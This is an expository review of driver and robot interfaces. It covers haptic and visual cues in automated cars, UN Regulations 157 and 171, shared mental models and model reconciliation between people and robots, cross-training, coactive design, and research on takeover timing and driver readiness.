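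In *Automation transparency* (2019), Kunze and colleagues tested an uncertainty display that combined a stylised heartbeat with a number. Participants did a visual search task while the simulated car drove. The display helped them become aware of the situation before critical moments and take over more safely, but it also increased their workload and interfered with the search task because they had to keep checking it. Kunze's group then explored moving the cues out of the instrument cluster, using a strip of light at the edge of the driver's vision and vibrations in the seat. A driver can notice a change in either without looking directly at it, but neither can show as much detail as a number.

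### Vibrations for a driver who is looking elsewhere

A busy driver can also learn about the road through touch. Pandey (2021) tested this in *Buzz Buzz* with a device that held two small vibrating motors against the driver's upper arm. Five vibration patterns stood for an accident, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal on the road and a closed road. Participants who received these cues had ten minutes beforehand to learn them.

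Participants then played Fruit Ninja, a fruit-slicing phone game, while a simulated Level 4 car drove for 16 minutes. Each cue came 25 seconds before its event. Pandey paused the drive to ask some participants about the events and questioned others at the end. The analysis covered 134 people, half of whom received no cues and could learn about the events only by looking up from the game.

| | With vibration cues | Without cues |
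|---|---|---|
| Events correctly identified, out of 5 | 4.33 | 3.25 |
| Looks at the road during the drive | 36 | 134 |
| Games played | 9.40 | 9.36 |

People with the cues identified significantly more events, although they looked at the road only about twice a minute, compared with eight times for the others. The cues had no significant effect on how many games people played or on their scores. On average, people rated the vibrations about 2 out of 5 for disruptiveness.

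Identifying an event was an easy test of the cues because each cue represented the right answer. Pandey also asked questions about all three levels of situation awareness, where the benefits were less consistent. The cues significantly improved perception for two of the five events, comprehension for two and projection for one. Each of these questions received fewer answers, so the experiment could have missed some real benefits.

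People also need to be able to tell the patterns apart. The roadworks cue was four short pulses on one motor followed by four on the other, while the animal cue was five pulses that alternated between the motors. Some participants found these two similar, and roadworks was the only event that the cues did not significantly help people identify. A designer adding ten more events would probably struggle to keep all the patterns distinct.

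The cues gave people information about the road but not about the car's intent. A driver who feels the pattern for roadworks does not know whether the car will change lanes, stop or ask for help. Pandey did not test whether the cues helped people take over, and the steering wheel in the simulator was not connected. Looking up less is an advantage only when nobody has to watch the road, as at Level 4.

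### Information and distraction

A more detailed display can improve a driver's understanding of the car but also make the driver more likely to miss something on the road. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 61 metres during a two-second glance at the dashboard. The original UN assistance rules address this by not counting the dashboard as an area relevant to driving when a car checks where the driver is looking. If a driver looks at it for five seconds at speeds above 10 kilometres an hour, the car must warn them to look back at the road.

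A head-up display can reduce the time drivers spend looking away from the road by putting information on the windscreen, in their line of sight. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) cite earlier experiments in which drivers with head-up displays reacted faster to events on the road, controlled the car better and had a lower workload than drivers with displays lower down. But they point out that a driver absorbed in a phone may not notice a warning on the windscreen.

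It also helps to separate information drivers need all the time from information they need only at certain moments. The active mode should always be visible, because a driver may want to check it at any time. A mode change that the driver did not command also needs a sound or vibration, since the driver has no reason to look for it. Planned manoeuvres and the reasons for them can appear shortly before the car acts and then disappear. If every detected cone and parked car stays on the screen, the driver may take longer to find the information that calls for action.

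### What UN rules require a car to show

Two UN regulations govern much of the information a car must give its driver about its mode. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* says that this system "performs the driving task instead of the driver" on motorway-type roads. Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible.

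The original 2020 text of Regulation 157 requires a dedicated visual signal for as long as the lane-keeping system is active. Part of the signal, such as a light on the steering wheel rim, must be easy to notice at the edge of the driver's vision. This part must change, for instance by flashing, when the car prompts the driver to take over. The driver can therefore notice the most important change of mode without reading an icon.

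Regulation 171 is more detailed because an assistance system can have many features. Switching the system on does not mean that every feature is working. A feature may be active, or on stand-by and doing nothing until conditions allow it to start. Under the original text, the car must tell the driver:

- whether the system or feature is active or on stand-by
- which manoeuvre is under way and which one the car intends to make
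- when the driver needs to do something specific
- when the system has reached one of its limits or detects one ahead
- when it detects a failure.

The regulation also requires that the controls and displays not cause confusion with the car's other systems. The assistance system's status must look clearly different from that of any automated driving system in the same car. If the driver switches the assistance off, the car may not automatically change to another system that continuously steers or controls speed. This keeps the driver from unknowingly ending up in another mode.

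The requirements cover mode and plans better than reasons and uncertainty. The car does not have to display detected objects, explain its actions or show how confident it is. It must notify the driver of an approaching system limit, but only if it can detect that limit. The manufacturer must report undetectable limits to the authority that approves the car and justify why they are safe. It must also explain the system's limits in material for drivers. A driver who has not read that material may get no warning of the undetectable limits.

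A first series of UN amendments, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), has since allowed assistance systems to start manoeuvres themselves and to operate without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel. The original text had mentioned system-initiated manoeuvres, with at least three seconds' notice where possible, but did not yet permit them. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN later removed the references to avoid misinterpretation. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 92 metres in three seconds, and in that time the driver would have to notice the message, check the traffic and decide whether to object.

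A second series followed in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The same session adopted a new regulation on automated driving systems and 92 amendments adapting existing regulations to them. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists a supplement to Regulation 157 among the proposals sent to that session.

The second series lets an assisted car overtake without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel during these manoeuvres on motorways but must keep them on elsewhere, according to the European Transport Safety Council's article *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026).

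GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records the debate in the UN working party that prepared the change. China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before extending them, and Norway's raised a similar question. The head of the task force replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. Norway welcomed stronger driver monitoring but warned that hands-off driving and manoeuvres the car initiates could make assistance too similar to automated driving. A driver whose car overtakes by itself could easily believe the car is also responsible for watching the road.

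## Shared mental models between people and machines

A person's mental model of a machine is their picture of how it behaves, which they use to explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. A driver who believes that an assisted car is responsible for watching the road, for example, has a faulty mental model of it.

Members of a team have a shared mental model if they understand the task and each other similarly enough to predict what the others will do. Psychologists developed this idea for teams of people, and roboticists have since tried to extend it to machines.

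### What team members share

Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed the idea of shared mental models in 1990. It offered an explanation of how expert teams coordinate smoothly without needing to talk, as DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus recount in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (2010). In *Team mental models and team performance* (2006), Lim and Klein summarise the four models that Cannon-Bowers and colleagues later thought an effective team should share.

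Suppose two people run a search robot together. Their equipment model covers the technology, such as how long the robot's battery lasts. Their task model covers procedures and conditions, such as which rooms to search first. Their team interaction model covers responsibilities and communication, such as who may order the robot out of the building. Their team model covers each member's knowledge, skills and weaknesses, such as one operator's trouble judging distances on video.

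Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, reduced the four models to two kinds, models of the task and models of the team. They had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a PC combat simulator. Pairs with more similar models of either kind later worked together better and performed better. Better teamwork, such as coordination and communication, fully accounted for the link between similar models and performance.

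The distinction between knowing the task and knowing the teammate also matters when one partner is a machine. An operator who knows every room in a building may still wrongly believe that the robot can climb stairs, and a better map would not correct that mistake.

### Agreement and accuracy

A person and a machine can share a mental model that is wrong. Suppose a robot and its operator use the same outdated floor plan, which shows an exit that someone has since bricked up. When the robot heads for the exit, the operator has no reason to object. This is a particular danger in supervision, because a supervisor who learns everything from the machine's display will share the machine's errors.

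Lim and Klein studied agreement and accuracy separately in 71 newly formed combat teams in the Singapore army. Ten weeks into training, they measured how similar the soldiers' mental models were to each other and to those of three experienced captains, whose models served as the standard of accuracy. Three weeks later, assessors rated each team on six exercises, such as securing a road junction and evacuating injured soldiers.

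Teams performed better when their members' mental models agreed with each other and with the experts' models. For models of the task, performance had a correlation of 0.29 with agreement between members and 0.42 with accuracy, meaning agreement with the experts. For models of teamwork, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.23. Lim and Klein also expected agreement between members to help more when their shared model was accurate, but they found no evidence of this.

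The accuracy of people's mental models is hard to separate from their similarity, because people whose models are all correct necessarily agree. Earlier experiments on accuracy had also produced conflicting results. Lim and Klein cite one that linked accuracy to better performance and another that found no significant link.

### Measuring what people share

To measure the soldiers' mental models, Lim and Klein gave each soldier 14 statements about the task, such as "Team members are cross-trained to carry out other members' tasks". The soldiers rated how closely related the statements were in each of the 91 possible pairs. A program called Pathfinder then turned each soldier's ratings into a network that linked the most closely related statements. Lim and Klein did the same with 14 statements about teamwork.

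The similarity of two networks is the number of links they share divided by the number of distinct links in the two combined. If one soldier's network links A–B, B–C and C–D, and another's links A–B, B–C and B–D, they share two of four links and score 0.5. The teams in the study averaged only 0.20, even though all the soldiers had received the same training.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined 23 studies to test whether the way shared mental models are measured affects the results. The table gives the models' correlations with two outcomes, corrected for unreliable measurement.

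| How researchers measured the models | Correlation with teamwork | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of how related ideas are | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Arranging ideas on a map or sorting cards | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Questionnaires with rating scales | −0.05 | 0.39 |

Questionnaires can capture what people know but not how they think it fits together. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus conclude that all the methods of measuring mental models predict performance, but only those that capture this structure predict how well a team works together. Each figure for teamwork comes from only three to six studies, and the questionnaire results varied widely.

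Researchers cannot use a teamwork questionnaire to study most machines. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review, describes a study of teams with different mixes of people and software agents in which the researchers could not evaluate the agents' models. A robot that uses an explicit plan is easier to study because researchers can compare its next action with the one its partner expects.

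This comparison is also more reliable than asking people whether they understand the robot, because people's sense of understanding was a poor indicator of their actual understanding in Ebisu and colleagues' maze experiment.

### What the machine needs to represent

For sharing to be mutual, the machine also needs models, meaning data and rules its software uses to choose actions. A search robot's task model contains its map, its goal and the time or effort each route requires. Its model of the operator might include what the operator can see and how long they usually take to answer.

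A robot needs a model of what the operator believes about it, such as whether they think it can climb stairs. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) keeps this estimate separate from the robot's own model. A designer may leave the estimate out because a robot can find its way around a building without it. The software then has no basis for selecting, from thousands of facts, the ones the operator doesn't already know.

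A robot's estimate of what its operator knows can easily be wrong, because showing a message does not mean that anyone has read it. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) describes the same problem between people in an army exercise. A critical event appeared on a shared display, but the brigade commander could not tell whether a staff member had noticed it, so he phoned to check. A robot could ask its operator to acknowledge important messages, but an operator who has to acknowledge everything may start doing so without reading.

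### Finding the smallest useful correction

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) propose a way to choose what to tell the operator. Earlier planning systems justified a plan using only their own model, which helps little if the person has a different one. Model reconciliation instead looks for changes to the person's model that would make the machine's plan the best one under that model too.

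Suppose a search robot has to reach a storeroom by either a 40-metre east corridor or a 70-metre west corridor. Its laser scanner has detected rubble across the east corridor, so the robot turns west. The operator's floor plan shows both corridors open.

If M_R is the robot's model, M_H is the operator's, and C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, the problem is:

C(π, M_R) = lowest cost in M_R, but C(π, M_H) > lowest cost in M_H

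Suppose the shortest route in a robot's model is 70 metres long, but the operator's model has a 40-metre route to the same place. The two models also differ in five ways that do not affect the route, such as a locked door upstairs and the battery level.

| What the robot displays | Its route compared with the shortest one in the operator's model | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 m against 40 m | The operator may take the turn for an error and send the robot back |
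| All six differences | 70 m against 70 m | The route makes sense once the operator finds the relevant line |
| "East corridor blocked" | 70 m against 70 m | The route makes sense at once |

The robot would not need to explain anything if the operator could already see the rubble on video. A full explanation could be useful before a mission, when the operator has time to read it, but during the search it distracts the operator from the video.

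To find the shortest explanation, the program starts with the operator's model and searches through possible corrections, adding one at a time, until the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model. It first tries corrections related to the robot's plan or the plan the operator expected. This order matters because the number of combinations grows quickly, from 64 with six possible corrections to more than a billion with 30.

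The robot sometimes has to report more than one fact. If the operator also knows of a 50-metre route through a workshop, hearing that the east corridor is blocked will lead them to expect that route instead. The robot then also has to report that the workshop door is locked. A simpler program that lists only the differences in the robot's planned actions would mention neither obstacle, because neither is on the robot's route.

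A short explanation can also stop working when the person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a wheeled robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. An operator who knows none of this may think tucking wastes time, and telling them that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to justify the step.

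But the operator may later learn that driving also requires a lowered torso, without learning that tucking lowers it. The plan would then seem to be missing a step. If the original explanation had included this effect of tucking, it would still hold after the operator learned of the requirement. Chakraborti and colleagues call such an explanation monotonic. The extra sentence is probably worthwhile for someone who will work with the robot for months, but less so for an operator with seconds to decide.

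Their method assumes that the robot already has the person's model and that the person can plan as well as the robot. Their initial tests measured how efficiently the algorithms found explanations for randomly generated problems, not whether people understood them. Several explanations may also tie for shortest. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users valued some more than others even when they were equivalent in theory.

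A more serious problem for supervision is that the corrections all bring the person's model closer to the machine's. If smoke shows up as rubble on the scan, the message "East corridor blocked" makes a needless detour look sensible. Chakraborti and colleagues note that the person could correct the robot's model instead. The display could make this practical by showing the scan behind the message and letting the operator mark the corridor as open.

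In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the operator starts the exchange with a question, such as why the robot is not using the east corridor. The planner would then add that route as a requirement and work out the consequences. This helps when the robot has a poor estimate of the operator's beliefs, but the operator has to notice the detour and have time to ask about it.

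### Learning by swapping roles

People can also build a shared mental model through practice. In cross-training, members of a human team temporarily swap jobs to learn what the others need. *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) adapted this for a task in which a person places three screws and a robot drills them. Some people like to place all the screws before the robot starts drilling, while others want it to drill each one as soon as it is placed.

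Training alternates between two phases in a virtual environment. In the forward phase, the person places the screws and the robot drills. The robot records what the person does in each situation and updates its estimate of what they will do next. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether the next screw will go on the left or the right, and gives this starting guess the weight of two observations. If the person then chooses left three times, the estimate for left rises to (1 + 3) / (2 + 3), or 80 per cent.

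In the rotation phase, the person and the robot swap roles. The person does the drilling, and the robot treats each of the person's choices as an example of what it should do. The program adds a fixed reward for taking that action in that situation, then calculates a new plan. Swapping roles also lets the person experience the task from the robot's side.

The experiment involved 36people recruited at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Some cross-trained with the robot, while the others kept their own role and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. Nikolaidis and Shah deliberately started the robot with a plan that differed from each person's preference. After training, people chose the drilling action they wanted at each stage, and the researchers calculated how many choices matched the robot's plan. Participants then did the task with a real industrial robot.

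| Measure | Cross-training | Rating the robot's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drilling actions that matched | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Time with person and robot both moving | 5.44 s | 3.18 s |
| Time the person spent waiting | 7.19 s | 10.17 s |
| Time the robot spent waiting | 4.61 s | 9.22 s |
| Agreement that the robot was trustworthy (1–5) | 4.05 | 3.00 |

All these differences were statistically significant. The person and robot moved at the same time for 71 per cent longer after cross-training. The paper also reports a 41 per cent decrease in people's waiting time, but the fall from 10.17 to 7.19 seconds is 29 per cent; the other group waited 41 per cent longer than the cross-trained group. The movement and waiting times come from only 20 participants, all of whom preferred to place the next screw while the robot was drilling the previous one.

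The matching score mainly measures how well the robot learned the person's preference, so it could rise even if the person learned nothing about the robot's limits. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of swapping roles, because cross-training gave the robot direct demonstrations of its job, while people in the other group could only rate what the robot had already done.

Nikolaidis and Shah cite research in which human teams with similar mental models did better than teams whose models were more accurate but less similar. Putting similarity first makes sense for two partners who have to keep out of each other's way, but a supervisor also has to recognise when the usual plan is wrong. In their experiment, participants who had cross-trained trusted the robot more, and some in the other group stood back while it moved. The experiment did not include a robot fault, so it does not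 show which group would have stopped a dangerous movement sooner.

### Deriving an interface from the work

Model reconciliation and cross-training change what people and machines know. Coactive design, a method from Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, starts with the work and determines what each partner has to see, expect and control. Christoffersen and Woods had argued in *How to make automated systems team players* (2002) that people need to see what automation is doing and will do next, and be able to redirect it. Johnson and colleagues use three requirements:

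- Observability means that each partner can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge of the task.
- Predictability means that each can rely on the other's actions when planning their own.
- Directability means that each can influence what the other does.

The designer divides a task into small steps and lists what each one requires. For each step, the designer assesses whether the robot can do it alone and whether the person could help, then does the same with the roles reversed. A partner may supply an ability the other lacks or make an unreliable step more reliable. The designer chooses which kinds of help to support and works out what information and controls that help requires.

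Johnson and colleagues use a simple example from Terry Fong's earlier work on a robot that could not always tell whether an obstacle was passable. A person could help only if they could see the obstacle, so the interface needed to show a picture of it. The person's answer had to change the robot's route. The robot also had to ask reliably before driving on, or the person would have to watch it constantly. Fong's solution was a handheld screen with the picture and a yes-or-no question.

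Johnson's team used coactive design in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot, with a communication delay of at least half a second. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose and attach it to a tap.

| Step | Robot | Operator | What the team provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the hose | Unable | Able | A virtual hose that the operator could drag into place to show the robot its position |
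| Positioning the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | A preview of the arm, green for possible positions and red for impossible ones, which the operator could adjust |
| Checking the grip | Unable | Able with a suitable view | A three-dimensional view from any angle, because the hand hid the hose from the camera |
| Keeping balance while walking | Able | Little help because of the delay | More reliable walking software |

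The team first tried to automate the grasp with a recorded sequence of actions. It often failed because the robot could not check its own grip and the operator had no chance to. The team then let the operator preview and approve each step. This made the robot observable and predictable but not directable enough, since any mistake still meant abandoning the sequence and recording a new one. Finally, the team let the operator change, repeat or skip steps.

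In the five hose runs, the operator used about ten sequences per run and intervened in half of them. Eight of the 50 sequences failed, and the team recovered every time. The operator gave 99 per cent of arm commands by moving the virtual arm and rarely controlled individual joints, but three of the five runs would have failed without the option to do so.

The team won with 52 of 60 possible points, ahead of the runner-up's 39. This is encouraging, but the contest was not a controlled comparison, because the teams also differed in their operators and walking software, and the winning team included the people who had developed the method.

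### Whether a machine can be a teammate

Klein and colleagues set out four requirements for people who work together. They must enter a "Basic Compact", an often unspoken agreement to work towards common goals, clear up misunderstandings and signal if they are going to drop out. They must also be able to predict one another's actions, redirect one another and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

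The paper derives ten challenges for automation from these requirements. Among other things, a machine would have to reveal its status and intentions, interpret its partners' signals, take part in negotiating goals, help direct attention and keep the effort of coordination low. These aims can conflict, because a robot that adapts to each worker may become harder for all of them to predict.

When ice forms on one wing of an aircraft, the automation can compensate for the uneven lift without drawing the crew's attention to the problem. The pilots may not realise anything is wrong until the automation nears the limit of what it can correct, and may then take over too late or be unprepared for how the aircraft handles. A human co-pilot flying the aircraft would probably mention the problem much earlier.

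Critics object that "teammate" overstates what machines do. The 2004 paper partly supports this objection, concluding that no automation then available or on the horizon could fully enter into the Basic Compact. It suggests that software agents might eventually be team members in the way "a young child or a novice can be", taking language literally and anticipating poorly.

People often predict what teammates will do by imagining how they themselves would think, and Klein and colleagues warn that this usually works badly with machines. A supervisor who thinks of a robot as a teammate may expect it to notice when the supervisor is distracted, or to report when it is in trouble, even if nobody designed it to do either. AI systems have become much better at language since that warning, but using language fluently does not commit a system to the team's goals, and may make people more likely to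 believe that it is committed.

One reply is that designers can draw requirements from teamwork without claiming that the machine is literally a teammate. Johnson and colleagues define interdependence by what the partners rely on each other for, and give the example of a train engine and a cargo car, neither of which has its own goals. Similarly, Cila (2022), in *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of cooperation to identify practical design issues, such as how an agent should offer and request help.

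This is a good defence of using the idea in design, but it does not justify describing the machine to its supervisor as a teammate. An engineer can require a robot to give a warning before it abandons a task, and still not suggest to the operator that the robot cares about the outcome. A list of what the robot will report and what it cannot detect is more useful to the operator than the word "teammate".

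Recent reviews still describe people and machines as teams. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) extends the four models of Cannon-Bowers and colleagues to people working with AI, but the decades of research it cites to link shared mental models with performance are about human teams. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on military command and control, points out that a shared mental model is harder to keep accurate when an AI system can change its behaviour as it learns.

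Suppose an operator has learned over several months that a search robot always avoids narrow doorways. After a software update, the robot starts driving through them, and the operator's experience now leads to wrong predictions. Model reconciliation could help by comparing the old and new software on the routes the operator uses, then announcing the changes that contradict what the operator expects.

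## Handing control back to a driver

A driver's understanding of what a car can do matters most when the car can no longer handle the situation and the driver has to take over. With conditional automation (Level 3), the driver may be reading or typing when the car detects that it is reaching a limit and issues a takeover request, and then has to turn back to the road in time. With partial automation (Level 2), the driver should already be watching the road, but the car may give no warning, because it cannot alert the driver to an obstacle that its sensors have missed. The driver then has to realise, from the view ahead alone, that the car is not going to brake.

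### The steps of a takeover

After a takeover request, the driver has to notice the alert, look at the road, get hands and feet to the controls, understand the situation and act. The steps can overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still searching for the danger.

| Step | What researchers can measure | What the measurement can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alert | Time until any response | Whether the driver knows what the alert means |
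| Looking at the road | Time until the eyes first rest on the road | Whether the driver has seen the hazard |
| Moving hands and feet | Time until the driver touches the wheel, a pedal or a button | Whether the movement was only a reflex |
| Understanding | Glances at mirrors, answers to questions afterwards | What the driver believed at the time |
| Acting | Time until the driver deliberately steers or brakes, and how hard | Whether another response would have been safer |

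In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) measured several of these steps in a simulator. Each of 57 drivers took over nine times on a motorway while doing a memory task of varying difficulty. Three beeps and a text message came seven seconds before the car would have hit a crash scene, and the driver had to press a button and change lanes to get past it. They analysed 466 takeovers.

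The researchers first tried to predict each driver's reaction times from age, experience and driving style. They then added measures of situation awareness and of spare capacity, meaning how far a driver's ability exceeds the demands of the task. Adding situation awareness reduced the prediction error by 9 to 10 per cent for the time drivers took to press the button and to look at the road, while adding spare capacity made no significant difference. For the time to the first deliberate use of the controls, spare capacity reduced the error by 12 per cent and situation awareness reduced it by 6 per cent.

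This suggests that an alert driver quickly looks back at the road and takes the wheel, but may still need time to work out what to do. The result for spare capacity is harder to interpret because drivers rated their own ability and the difficulty of the task after each takeover. Someone who had just struggled would probably give a lower rating, whatever their capacity beforehand.

### Time budgets and distance

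The time budget is the time between the alert and the moment when it is too late to act. *"Take Over!"* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared budgets of five and seven seconds in a simulator with 32 people who were using a tablet when the alert came. People given five seconds decided what to do sooner but generally drove worse. Drivers partly adapt to the time they have, so a quick response in an urgent test does not show that a short budget is safe.

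At 72 mph, roughly the speed of one of the fatal crashes described below, a car covers about 32 metres a second. Suppose a stationary vehicle blocks the lane, and the time budget T runs until the car would hit it at constant speed. If the car travels at v and the driver can brake at a, it needs v²/2a metres to stop. The latest moment to start braking, counted from the alert, is:

latest start = T − v/2a

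Hard braking on a dry road might reach 7 metres per second squared. At that rate the car needs 74 metres to stop, so the driver has to start braking at least 2.3 seconds before the time budget runs out.

| Time budget | Distance to the obstacle at 72 mph | Latest start of hard braking after the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 129 m | 1.7 s |
| 5 s | 161 m | 2.7 s |
| 7 s | 225 m | 4.7 s |
| 8 s | 258 m | 5.7 s |
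| 12 s | 386 m | 9.7 s |

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. A car at 72 mph travels 87 metres in that time. If the car asked the driver to take over five seconds before it would reach an obstacle, a driver who took 2.7 seconds would start braking at the last moment when the car could still stop. Steering around the obstacle can take less distance, but the next lane must be free, and the driver needs time to check it.

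Takeovers were faster when the situation was urgent and when the driver had already experienced one in the same experiment. They were also faster with an alert that used sound or vibration than with a visual-only alert or none. Holding a device or doing a visual task slowed drivers. Age had no consistent effect. Conditions with longer average takeover times also had a wider spread, so designing for the average driver will leave the slowest drivers short of time, especially when many are holding phones.

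Simulator results may not apply to real roads because earlier takeovers affect later ones. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, each takeover followed only 30 to 60 seconds of automated driving, and participants knew that another was coming. A driver on a real motorway may receive a takeover request after months without one.

Azimi and colleagues found that the type of hazard affected people's driving during a takeover more than what they had been doing beforehand. In a simulator, 38 people took over when a pedestrian stepped into the road or a crashed vehicle blocked a lane. Before taking over, they had no other task, held a conversation or did a spoken memory task. Manoeuvres around the pedestrian took longer and varied more, perhaps because a pedestrian, unlike a crashed vehicle, may keep walking, stop or turn back.

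Azimi and colleagues' results do not show that secondary tasks are harmless. Both of their tasks left the drivers' eyes and hands free, whereas Zhang and colleagues found delays with visual tasks and handheld devices. Azimi and colleagues also recorded the car's movements only once a second, too seldom to reveal small differences in timing.

### Why a fast takeover can be a poor one

Suppose two cars each alert their driver seven seconds before reaching an obstacle. The first driver swerves into the next lane after 1.5 seconds without looking in the mirror. The second looks up, sees the obstacle, checks the mirror and starts to change lanes after 3.5 seconds, with 3.5 seconds left. The first driver took over two seconds faster but could have hit a car alongside.

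In Liang and colleagues' data, drivers who took longer to make a deliberate control input also tended to check their side mirrors more, so some of the delay may have been useful. An alert that eliminated it could shorten the average takeover time but make lane changes more dangerous.

Researchers commonly judge the quality of a takeover by the shortest time to collision, the largest steering angle and the strongest braking. These measures detect an abrupt swerve or a near-collision, but a driver who changes lanes smoothly without looking will score well if the lane happens to be empty. Hard braking is also ambiguous, because it may be the right response to a pedestrian but can leave a following lorry too little room to stop.

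Spare capacity predicted how much risk drivers felt better than situation awareness did, reducing the error by 26 per cent rather than 13 per cent. But Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which drivers' ratings of their takeovers did not match measurements of how they drove, so a driver who feels in control may have missed the danger.

### Staged, adaptive and multisensory alerts

A staged alert tells the driver to get ready before it asks them to take over. A car approaching roadworks might announce them 12 seconds ahead and issue the takeover request seven seconds ahead. This gives the driver five more seconds, or 161 metres at 72 mph, to put down a phone and look at the road. Staged alerts work for limits the car can predict, such as roadworks on its map, but not for a sudden sensor failure. Drivers may learn to ignore the first warning if the car often gives it and then doesn't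 need them to take over.

Adaptive alerts change with the situation or the driver. Gomaa and colleagues tested time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds for taking over with 37 people in simulated rural and urban driving. In a separate experiment with 29 people, they compared alerts on the windscreen with alerts on a lower screen. The participants typed or did a visual search while the car drove. The researchers suggest longer budgets and windscreen alerts when the surroundings are complex and there is no immediate hazard, and shorter budgets and lower-screen alerts when the surroundings are simple and there is a hazard.

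Advice to shorten the time budget needs caution. A brief, urgent alert may prompt a quick reaction, but Gold and colleagues found that drivers drove worse when they had less time. If the car detects a hazard 12 seconds ahead but waits until four seconds remain, it travels 258 metres before it alerts the driver. An urgent tone could convey the same urgency without delaying the alert.

Alerts that use more than one sense help reach drivers who are doing different things. Someone watching a film with headphones may miss a chime but feel the seat vibrate. Azimi and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that alerts combining sound, sight and touch generally produced faster and more reliable responses than alerts using one sense. But drivers can't tell from vibration and sound what they should do, so they may respond quickly and then have to work out why the alert came.

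Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, added the smell of peppermint to a short beep without speech, which was always the actual request to take over. Participants first spent 20 minutes in monotonous automated driving. In some trials, the experimenter followed a prompt to release the scent when the beep sounded, and in others three seconds before it.

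Technical problems left only 33 of the 54 planned trials, from 18 people. Participants reported noticing the scent in 8 of 13 trials when the prompt came with the beep, but in only 2 of 8 when it came earlier. The timing conditions also used different driving scenarios, so the experiment cannot show which timing works better.

Scent is a slow way to alert a driver. In a pilot test, people noticed the scent about three seconds after the experimenter sprayed it, and a car at 72 mph covers 97 metres in that time. Smell also lingers, so the driver may still notice it after the danger has passed. It could at most prepare a driver for a later request to take over, and Wang and colleagues do not propose it as a warning on its own.

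### How reliable automation reduces readiness

An alert can direct a driver's attention back to the road, but it cannot restore everything the driver lost while the automation was working. Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about people who monitor industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave people to handle the rest, including failures too difficult for the automation. Operators therefore have to do the hardest part of the job with little recent practice.

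Bainbridge also pointed out that people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens. Even an attentive operator needs time to work out what the process is doing. Operators get fewer chances to practise when the automation is more reliable, so those supervising the most reliable systems may need the most training.

For a driver, these losses develop over different periods. A driver who looks at a phone for ten seconds at 72 mph travels more than 320 metres, and the surrounding traffic may have changed completely in that time. After half an hour of uneventful driving, the driver may be looking at the road without expecting to act. Drivers who commute hands-free for months get less practice at judging when to brake.

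Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) analysed 18 experiments in their meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They found that more automation improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. But it worsened situation awareness and people's performance when the automation failed. These harms were most likely when automation went from helping people analyse information to choosing actions for them.

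A car that steers and brakes has already crossed that boundary. The experiments suggest that smooth routine driving is poor evidence that the driver is ready for a failure. They were not specifically about cars, so we can't tell from them how much worse a driver will respond after an hour of automated motorway driving.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

Many safeguards for partial automation aim to keep the driver's eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether this was enough in three test-track experiments, in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automated car did not respond.

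Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. The researchers had also explained the system's limits and told drivers they were responsible for supervising it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed into the object while looking at it.

Victor and colleagues explain this as a mismatch between what drivers expected and what the car did. After the car had driven for half an hour without a mistake, some drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it, so they didn't understand that they had to act. In terms of situation awareness, they perceived the object but wrongly projected what would happen next.

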